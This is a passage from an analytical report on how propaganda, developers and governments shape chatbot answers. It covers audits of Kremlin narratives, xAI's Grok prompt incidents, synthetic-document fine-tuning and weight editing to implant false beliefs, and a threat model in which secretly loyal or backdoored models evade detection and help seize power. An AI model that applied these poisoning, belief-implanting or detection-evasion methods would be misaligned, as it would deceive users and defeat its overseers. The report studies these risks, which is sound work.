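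This explains well where the failures happen, but it is a weaker argument against grooming. An invented event has no honest coverage at first, so a propagandist who makes up a story creates the void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that this one does, since the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. Copying in bulk will still fill some gaps, even if the network isn't aiming at them.

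The two explanations suggest different remedies. Developers can block a hostile network's sites, but if the problem is missing information, someone has to report on the neglected subjects, or the chatbot has to show users that it found only one source.

### Why the audits disagree

The findings of later audits differ even more widely. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built a system that automatically writes questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, written when the work appeared in the journal PNAS in December 2026, they report putting 6,000 questions to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 responses. Less than 10% of responses agreed with Kremlin narratives when the questions came from propaganda, and an even smaller share did when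 the questions came from news. More than half of the responses that presented the Kremlin's view of an event also cast doubt on it.

Two months earlier, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) had found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. The Index (GDI) built all its questions from data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and GDI says it had not. Mistral answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation.

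FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, examined the sources that chatbots cited on international conflicts. It found that most of the time the chatbots cited propaganda that suited America's adversaries.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, with a third of prompts seeking misinformation | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 33.55% |
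| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts about the network's claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even if the answer disputes it | 70% and 71% |
| FDD | International conflicts | Citing propaganda | Most of the time |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of questions. Let v be the share of questions that fall into a data void, a the rate at which a chatbot repeats propaganda on those questions, and b the rate on all the others. The overall rate is then

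va + (1 − v)b

Suppose a is 70% and b is 2%. If every question in the audit falls into a void, the result is 70%. If half of them do, it is 36%, and if one in a hundred does, it is 2.7%. The same chatbot could produce any of these results. The figure that matters to the public depends on how often real users ask questions that fall into voids, and only the companies know that. Alyukov and colleagues have asked them to publish summary data on how people use chatbots.

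How answers are scored matters almost as much. GDI counted Claude's cautious reply about Volnoye as repeating the claim, although GDI says an answer may cite a hostile source if it names the source and gives context. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%. If only those answers count, the rates fall from about 70% to about 34% for Mistral and 20% for Claude. These rates are still high, but they measure how often a model states a claim as fact, while the headline rate measures how often it repeats one at all.

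Counting citations can overstate or understate a chatbot's reliance on propaganda, because the chatbot may cite a propaganda site to refute it or repeat the site's story without naming it. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without leaving citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from its answers. NewsGuard notes that even refutations can do some harm, because they send readers to the site. Greene and Shapiro measured citation, agreement and uncorrected Kremlin views separately, and a different company did best on each. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions, and Claude almost always corrected them.

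Retrieval makes a chatbot's answers depend partly on chance. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a Russian capture to stating the capture as fact. Answers also depend on timing, because a chatbot that searches the web can find a fact-check only after someone has written one. Subject and wording matter too. ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state-linked sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees, and that biased questions influenced ChatGPT most. AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models* describes a benchmark from Estonia that controls for some of these effects by asking about 14 topics in neutral, misleading and malicious wording, in three languages.

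Greene and Shapiro's low figure is probably the best guide for ordinary questions to the leading chatbots, because their sample is by far the largest and they did not choose questions for their difficulty. It is a poor guide for the rare question on an obscure event, where GDI's result is more relevant. It may also be a poor guide to other kinds of model. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) notes that nearly all systematic audits of bias have covered commercial models with safety training rather than the open models that anyone can download and adapt.

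### What retrieval can change

Audits show what a chatbot does with whatever sources it happens to find, but Li and colleagues controlled the sources. They asked four models, in the languages of the countries involved, which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, and supplied articles from the claimants' state media. For example, a question in Russian about Crimea might come with articles from Russian outlets only, or from both Russian and Ukrainian outlets.

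When the models read only one country's media, their answers differed more across languages. State media in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners, had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. Mixing the claimants' media made the answers more consistent across languages.

The mixture also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues used as their measure of accuracy. That measure favours models that retrieve Wikipedia, and for a disputed territory there may be no agreed owner to check answers against. The four models are also fairly old, so newer ones may handle conflicting sources better. Giving both sides equal space is also difficult. In the part of the dataset the researchers analysed, Russia's controlled outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukraine's had 4,066.

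Blocking known propaganda sites at this stage had mixed results in a test by GDI, which gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites turned up in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to show a difference either way. A list of official sites would not keep the claims out if other websites had copied them, as most sites carrying Chinese state wording had.

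### Has planted text reached the weights?

The chatbot audits mostly measure retrieval, so they can't show that the Pravda network has changed what any model learned. *Pravda in the pipeline*, from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for evidence in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect, although many ordinary sites do the same.

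A monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single release, they would have made up 0.002% of it. DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues' 250-document finding as a warning, but that finding concerned a unique trigger, so it is more relevant to a story about an obscure village than to claims about a widely reported war.

DFRLab also tried to extract propaganda from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the start of an article and seeing whether it supplied the rest. Most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data, so this could not test the network itself. The researchers used older material instead:

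| Material | In Common Crawl? | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 with a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Only empty pages, in those checked | No |
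| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a documentary about the Iraq War | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |

Common Crawl missed the text of the Glassbridge articles because the sites load it with a script that runs in the reader's browser, and Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts. The Doppelgänger pages were in the archive, but Meta may have filtered them out before training, or the model may have seen them too rarely to memorise them.

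These tests show that state propaganda can get into a model's weights, but not that the model treats it as true. A model that can recite the RT article may still call the story false when someone asks about it, and DFRLab tested a base model, before any post-training. DFRLab's statement that LLM training data "has already been compromised" therefore goes further than its evidence about the Pravda network. A convincing test would be to question newer models about the network's claims with web search switched off, and compare their answers with those of models trained before the claims appeared.

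DFRLab expects smaller developers to be the most exposed, because they rely more on public archives and filter them less. Some have begun to address this. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes an open model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data.

### Content that governments pay for

The clearest written evidence of intent comes from campaigns for Israel. American law requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts, so the public can read what the clients ordered. In August 2026 the Guardian investigated the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed think tank that had published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, in nine days. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian computer security site, summarises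 the Guardian's findings and the filings.

Almost every report was titled with a question someone might ask a chatbot, on subjects such as famine in Gaza and accusations of genocide. The reports looked academic, with tables and references to the World Bank and United Nations bodies, but they had no named authors. Journalists found no sign that the institute existed as a separate legal entity. The site also had a file meant to help language models read its contents.

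According to the filings, a company called Piro registered as an agent of Havas Media Germany, an advertising firm acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. One contract covers research and information material for Israel's foreign ministry, and two orders to Piro total $1 million. Piro advertises a service that tailors material to how language models evaluate a page's credibility.

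After the first press coverage, the institute added a statement about its funding and a notice on every page. It maintains that the sponsor doesn't choose subjects, see drafts or approve conclusions. These disclosures help visitors to the site, but a chatbot's summary may leave them out. When journalists tested ChatGPT with web search, it found several of the institute's reports and warned about the dispute over the site's origins. Antipov found no evidence that any particular model had learned from the reports.

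In a separate contract, Clock Tower X, a company owned by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, explicitly agreed to create websites and content that would influence how GPT models frame their answers. It built ten sites about Israel. Common Crawl captured their pages 912 times between January and June 2026, and Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini cited them in some tests.

Researchers have had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from how its websites behave, whereas this campaign's purpose is stated in its contract. But this campaign left a much smaller trace in the archive, and the 912 captures may include the same pages several times. No one has yet tied either campaign to a change in any model's weights. Both can already reach users through retrieval, which costs far less than running a newspaper industry.

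## How developers and governments steer a model's knowledge and opinions

A company that trains its own model does not need to poison the data, because it controls every stage of training. To change the model's answers on a subject, it can add an instruction to the system prompt, choose the sources the model consults, train it on preferred answers or on documents that assert a claim, or edit a stored fact in the weights. Instructions are the easiest of these to add and the easiest for outsiders to spot.

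Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is the best-documented case, mainly because xAI has had to explain Grok's behaviour in public several times.

### Instructions in the system prompt

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had made the change without approval. It gave a similar explanation three months later (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

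On 14 May 2025, Grok spent several hours telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that one of these users was a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised new checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

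xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts, so outsiders could read the next change for themselves. In early July the company added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, which had brought back old instructions to speak bluntly, risk offending people and match the tone of the post being answered. By xAI's account these had led Grok to echo extremist users, and the underlying model was not at fault. But another assistant with the same instructions might have refused to praise Hitler, so Grok's training may have mattered too. xAI's explanation included no test that would separate the two causes.

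People noticed the May change because it produced strange replies on unrelated topics such as baseball. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Publishing prompts makes this kind of steering easier to catch, provided the published text is the text in use, but it reveals nothing about training.

### The sources a model consults

Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the MechaHitler posts, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about topics such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Users could see these searches in the reasoning it displayed. xAI explained that when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none because it was an AI, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said because xAI had made it. xAI said this behavior was unintended and changed the prompt.

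If that explanation is right, an owner can influence a model without giving any instructions, just by being famous and having many opinions online. The effect on users was the same as if someone had ordered it. A covert loyalty to an executive, which the next section covers, would be harder to detect because a model with that loyalty need not search for the executive by name.

Musk has also built his own source, Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. He wants it to replace Wikipedia, which he considers biased to the left. Grok writes the articles, though many early ones closely followed Wikipedia's. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that Grokipedia was much more likely than Wikipedia to cite sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. They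 found dozens of citations to the white nationalist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

Grokipedia can also influence other companies' models. The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia in answers on several obscure subjects. Data voids on such subjects also let in Russian propaganda.

| Event | Intended | Accidental, by xAI's account | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
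| February 2025: prompt shields Musk and Trump | By the employee who wrote it | – | Whether anyone senior wanted it |
| May 2025: "white genocide" replies | The political instruction | Its appearance in unrelated conversations is hard to explain any other way, though xAI did not say so | Who made the change, and why |
| July 2025: extremist posts | A blunter, less "politically correct" Grok | The return of old instructions, and their effect | How much the model's training contributed |
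| July 2025: searches for Musk's views | – | The whole behaviour | What in training led to it |
| October 2025: Grokipedia | An alternative to Wikipedia | – | How much of it Grok has learned from |

### Training on preferred answers

Liu and colleagues found that prompts have less effect on a model whose training has already given it a firm lean. A developer who wants a lasting change therefore has a reason to build it into the example answers and ratings used in training.

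Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI had instructed the people who train Grok, in internal documents, to watch for "woke ideology". That summer Musk publicly called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. xAI and Musk clearly wanted to change Grok's politics, but it is harder to say what the training achieved. Grok 4.3 scored 43 points lower than Grok 4 on the even-handedness prompts described earlier. Different teams ran the two tests, but the scores for Google's and OpenAI's models hardly changed between them, so Grok's behavior probably did change. The lower score could come from style, from a change in what the model refuses, or from deliberate training.

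Such training may not affect every subject equally. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the resulting shift weakened as questions moved further from the politics in the data, though it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. This result is milder than the country-music result described earlier, and a developer can't assume either pattern will hold for its own model without testing it.

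### Documents that assert a claim

Example answers teach a model what to reply. A developer who wants the model to treat a false claim as fact and reason from it can use synthetic document fine-tuning, which imitates how models originally learn facts. Researchers linked to Anthropic developed the technique for safety purposes, such as replacing dangerous knowledge with harmless errors or testing whether a model misbehaves when it falsely believes that nobody is watching.

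Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a version with three steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. One described a world where bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.
2. A language model planned and wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, then criticised and revised them.
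3. They trained a finished assistant, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document stopped the model from bringing up cakes in every conversation. Training on documents of many kinds worked much better than training on paraphrases of the original description, probably because a textbook, a recipe and a safety manual each show a different consequence of the claim.

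Musk proposed something similar in June 2025, when he said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting errors and adding missing information, and then train on the result. The same procedure would work just as well for inserting falsehoods. xAI has not shown publicly how much of the plan it carried out.

### Editing a stored fact

A developer can also try to change one fact by arithmetic, without writing any documents. Part of each layer in a language model works somewhat like a lookup table. When the model reads about a subject, it produces a pattern of internal activity, a list of numbers k. A grid of weights W turns that pattern into another list, Wk, which carries information about the subject. To make the model produce new information v instead, an editor can add to W the change

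Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying this by k gives v − Wk, so (W + Δ)k = v, as intended. For a different pattern q, the output changes by

Δq = (v − Wk)(kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

which is zero if q has no overlap with k. The edit therefore changes the chosen fact and leaves unrelated ones alone. Real methods are more elaborate. AlphaEdit, the one that Slocum and colleagues tested, restricts the change to directions that a large set of other facts does not use.

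The formula may also explain why editing a fact can fail to change a model's answers to related questions. A person who learned that cakes bake at 450 °F would expect a bakery's ovens to wear out sooner. An edited model may repeat the new temperature without drawing that conclusion, because a question about how often a bakery must replace its ovens may never produce the pattern k, and the edit has no effect without it.

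### How deeply implanted beliefs hold

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents, AlphaEdit and persuasive system prompts as ways to instill 24 false claims in a model. They tested whether the model used a claim in indirectly related work, whether it stuck to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true ones. The indirectly related work included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge a model, they told it that its training had included something false and asked what it "actually" believed, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

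| Method | Uses the claim in related tasks | Keeps to it under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually | Often gives it up |
| AlphaEdit | Seldom | Seldom |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, except for some glaring falsehoods |

When challenged, models trained on synthetic documents often defended the implanted claims with details from the invented world. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, rarely abandoned implanted claims even after reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350 °F, but it still settled on 450 °F.

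The method was limited mainly by how plausible the false claims were. These ranged from invented recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Even before this training, the model leaned towards some of the false claims about recent events, because the true events had been surprising, so success with those claims is weaker evidence that the method works.

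Tests of the model's internal activity gave similar results. Linear probes, which are simple detectors trained on that activity to tell true statements from false ones, mostly classed the implanted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed every invented event set after the model's training data ended, and three of the five set before. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since invented documents may leave other traces. The probes seem to have relied partly on how often the synthetic texts used words expressing surprise.

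Later work has only slightly narrowed the gap between stating a fact in a prompt and training a model on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to believe whatever facts appear in their instructions, using 200 to 500 documents for each practice fact. These models believed new facts more firmly than ordinary models did, but they gave way when a user kept pushing back, unlike models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

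An Alignment Forum post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, doubts that "belief" is precise enough for these comparisons. It describes models as having belief-like tendencies that may not agree with one another, and the gravity example supports this. Implanting one claim can also alter others. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model updated related beliefs to fit the false claim, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept those beliefs stable but didn't always update the related ones.

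The results suggest that a propagandist who controls training could have some success. The claims that took hold best were about recent or little-known events, and governments often want their own version of such events accepted. Denying a famous event would probably be harder. A model trained this way would also fail the test, described earlier, of responding to evidence. However, Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts, not doctrines or values, and their pressure tests used argument more than documents. A company that wanted to implant a whole false history would have to keep thousands of claims consistent, and nobody has published a test of that.

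### Favouring the maker or an advertiser

A developer may care more about sales than politics. DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, includes some that ask a chatbot to compare itself with its rivals. Some models favoured their own developer's products. That doesn't show that anyone trained them to, because a model that has learned which company's assistant it is may rank itself first for the same reason Grok looked up Musk's views. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed manipulative prompts.

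There is no comparable evidence that a major chatbot secretly favours companies in exchange for payment. But a developer could easily plant company preferences like those in Graf and colleagues' experiment during post-training, when no later stage would erode them.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. Users can see for themselves whether the advertisements are labelled and separate. To check for influence, someone would have to ask versions with and without advertising the same questions, or compare answers about a company before and after it became an advertiser.

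General consumer law already covers hidden payments. American law forbids deceptive commercial practices, and in 2023 Federal Trade Commission staff warned that AI products should make clear which output is paid for. European Union law forbids traders from presenting paid promotion as editorial content. Neither rule fits as well when a model favours its developer's own products, since nobody has paid for the promotion and the developer may not have intended the bias.

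### China's rules on data and answers

The Chinese government regulates both what models learn and what they produce. Its 2023 rules for public AI services require content to uphold "core socialist values". The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, adds numerical requirements for services that can shape public opinion. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were among the organisations that helped draft the standard.

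Before collecting data from a source, which can be a website, a supplier or an existing dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. For example, if 6% of a news site's pages contain such material, the company cannot use the other 94% either. The company must check again after collection, and filter everything that remains. The 29 relevant kinds of risk include ordinary harms as well as political ones, but a 2024 draft of a companion standard, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists violations of socialist core values first.

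Finished models must also pass a test in which at least 90% of sampled outputs are free of the listed risks, and companies must work to bring answers closer to scientific common sense and "mainstream perception". A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out forbidden content, and must answer all others. A chatbot would therefore break the rule by declining every question about Chinese politics, even though it could comply by giving the official version.

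Alongside its political controls, the standard requires regular checks for backdoors and separate staff for writing and reviewing training examples. These are sensible defences against poisoning by outsiders.

It is uncertain how closely companies follow China's generative AI safety standards. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* interprets them as a response to leaders' fear of output the Communist Party finds objectionable, but expresses doubt that companies racing to release new models will follow them fully. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, relays the regulator's statement that four of the main chatbot services, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, have tightened their review of training data and answers.

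Newer rules cover chatbots that imitate people. Under a draft described in *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), developers were to train on datasets that fit core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture, and to guard against data poisoning. Five government bodies issued the final measures in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, according to the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

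### The American order against "woke AI"

President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles require these models to be truthful and admit uncertainty, and to be neutral tools that don't manipulate answers to suit "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion; quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

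The order then forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception is close to a disclosure rule, and would allow an openly partisan chatbot. The order's example of a dogma, DEI, is less even-handed because it names only one side's ideas. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the guidance used "woke" only when giving the order's title, and otherwise read like the rules for any high-risk contract.

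Under the guidance, agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, filters, the results of bias tests, any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, which would include adjustments to pass China's tests. They should avoid demanding model weights where they can. Agencies had to add the guidance to their procurement policies by 11 March 2026, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

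Turning the principles into contract terms proved difficult. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, published a draft clause in March 2026 that required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft removed that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, so vendors would have had to ensure compliance. Sun Media's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that a model produces probable answers and can't guarantee accurate ones.

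The clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 is much weaker. It no longer bans partisan judgements but requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause doesn't define, and suspend them at any time.

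Critics were relieved but not satisfied. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but fears that officials could call whatever they dislike "ideological". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause still left some room for political pressure, but less than before.

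The Pentagon has returned to the original language. The budget office's guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them anyway. Harper reports that on 20 October 2026, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent the armed services template contract terms for enforcing the principles, saying that compliance was mandatory but that each service could adapt the wording to its own purchases.

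| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Public services that can shape opinion | Models that federal agencies buy |
| Training data | Sampling, a 5% limit per source, filtering of everything | No limits; agencies may ask how a model was trained |
| Answers | 90% of samples free of listed risks | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy under the GSA clause; neutrality under the order |
| Pressure on the company | Registration and penalties | Loss of a contract |

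The American rules differ greatly in that they leave a company free to sell any model it likes to customers outside the government. But few developers will want to maintain a separate model for the government, so a condition of purchase can affect the version the public uses. Federal pressure has also gone beyond contract terms. According to Sun Media, Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Trump ordered agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said it was no longer a security threat. The dispute was about military use of the models, not their opinions, but other developers could draw conclusions from it.

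Officials also have no agreed measure of political bias to enforce. In a Washington Post analysis cited by Sun Media, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and never gave only right-leaning arguments. But GPT-5.5 did well on Anthropic's even-handedness prompts, so an official could pass or fail the same model by choosing the test.

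### What an owner may do with its product

The strongest defence of a developer's freedom to shape a model's opinions is that developers should have the same right as a newspaper's owner, who may choose its editorial line. Somebody has to choose the example answers, and if no neutral corpus exists, a rule against shaping a model's opinions would forbid every model or, more likely, give the choice to the government. The Chinese standard shows what can happen when the government chooses. Users who dislike Grok can use another chatbot, and a market with several openly different chatbots may serve them better than one official idea of balance. US law tends to support this position. The Supreme Court wrote in 2024 that the First Amendment protects the choices social networks make in arranging other people's posts, although it has not decided how far this covers a chatbot's answers.

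Chatbots differ from newspapers in ways that weaken the comparison. A newspaper's readers all see the same page, so rivals can quote it and complain, whereas a chatbot writes each answer privately and perhaps nobody else ever sees it. People also pass on a chatbot's text as their own, so a slant can reach readers who don't know that a chatbot was involved. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can also adjust its argument to each reader's objections, as the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents did.

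A large audience doesn't by itself make an owner's influence illegitimate, for a chatbot any more than for a newspaper. But it makes a hidden slant more harmful, and makes it less reasonable to expect users to discover one for themselves. An owner who announces a conservative or socialist chatbot has a good claim to be left alone. That claim is much weaker if the owner advertises a model as "maximally truth-seeking", as Musk does with Grok, and trains it to prefer the owner's opinions, because users didn't agree to that. Publishing prompts helps, and would have exposed the instruction of February 2025, but it wouldn't have exposed 40,000 documents in the training data. Laws on disclosing that data, covered in a later section, mostly require summaries.

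## Secret loyalties to a hidden party

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it disposed to advance a particular party's interests without telling the people who run, test or use it. Researchers call that party the principal, which could be a government, a company or a single person. Training a chatbot to share its owner's politics changes what it tells people, but someone who trains a model to serve their interests could gain much more, especially if the model writes software, advises officials or helps to build its own successor.

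*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) distinguishes a secret loyalty from an open one, such as when a company writes a preference for itself into its model's published rules. The paper's example from a deployed product is Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions, but this isn't a secret loyalty by the paper's own definition if xAI is right that nobody intended it.

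### From fixed triggers to free choice

Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty operates, and action breadth is how much latitude the model has in acting on it. A fixed-trigger backdoor is at the low end of both.

| | The model does one set thing | The model chooses what would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on one cue** | Backdoor: a code phrase makes a coding assistant insert a particular flaw | Password loyalty: the phrase makes the assistant work for a foreign government by whatever means the job allows |
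| **Looks for opportunities all the time** | Standing bias: the assistant recommends one company's products whenever they are relevant | Strategic loyalty: the assistant considers in every task whether it could help the principal and whether anyone would notice |

Unlike a backdoor, where the attacker decides in advance what the model will do, a strategic loyalty gives the model only a goal, and the model works out how to pursue it in situations the attacker never foresaw. A large model can already identify the leading politicians and governments and roughly describe what they want, so the attacker wouldn't have to teach it that. Getting the model to pursue those interests consistently is probably harder.

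In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think the difference between a backdoor and a strategic loyalty depends mainly on the model's abilities. The same poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might lead a more capable one to scheme. They judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness to scheme for an attacker, but might acquire them soon.

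### The threat argument

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use secretly loyal AI systems to seize power. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Together with the later work by Kwon and colleagues, the argument has five premises:

1. Someone wants a powerful model to serve them secretly.
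2. That person or group can get access to the model's training, or to the finished model.
3. The loyalty survives any later training.
4. It escapes detection.
5. The loyal model passes it on to its successors, which become more capable and gain control of more important systems.

The five premises are not independent. A chief executive with the motive already has the access, and may also be in charge of the people who would look for the loyalty. So if each premise had an even chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be higher than the roughly 3% it would be if they were independent.

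### Motive and access

The motive to plant a secret loyalty grows as people give models more work. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), Kwon and colleagues' summary of their paper, mentions military targeting, classified networks used by millions of military personnel, and research in national laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have the resources and a record of sabotaging other countries' technology. They doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, since ransomware and theft pay better.

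Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk. A leader who had replaced most employees with obedient AI systems could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and no other human would need to know. Senior executives can also override security controls and explain unusual access as ordinary business.

The main objection to the first premise is that these people have easier ways to get what they want. An owner can openly give a chatbot political views, and a foreign government can steal a model instead of corrupting it. A failed attempt could also end in prosecution, although Banerjee and Aarne note that American computer-crime law is untested against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. The objection is stronger against a plan to influence opinion than against a plan to seize power, which would need secrecy.

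Outsiders can sometimes get text into a model's training data, but they have little control over its effect. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. That was a simple backdoor, and they think it is unclear whether such an indirect method could instil a sophisticated loyalty. Insiders have access to the example answers and ratings used in post-training, and can study the filters they need to get past.

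*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, suggests that the easiest route for an insider at present is probably to replace a widely used model with a disloyal copy that nobody has audited. The insider might therefore not need to poison anything. Companies' own use of their models may also be poorly protected. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

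Technical difficulty may still protect against a lone employee. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee expects that instilling a dangerous loyalty will be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI. The attacker would then have to instruct an AI in fairly plain language, which the developer could monitor. This protection fails if the attacker also controls the monitoring.

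### Surviving later training

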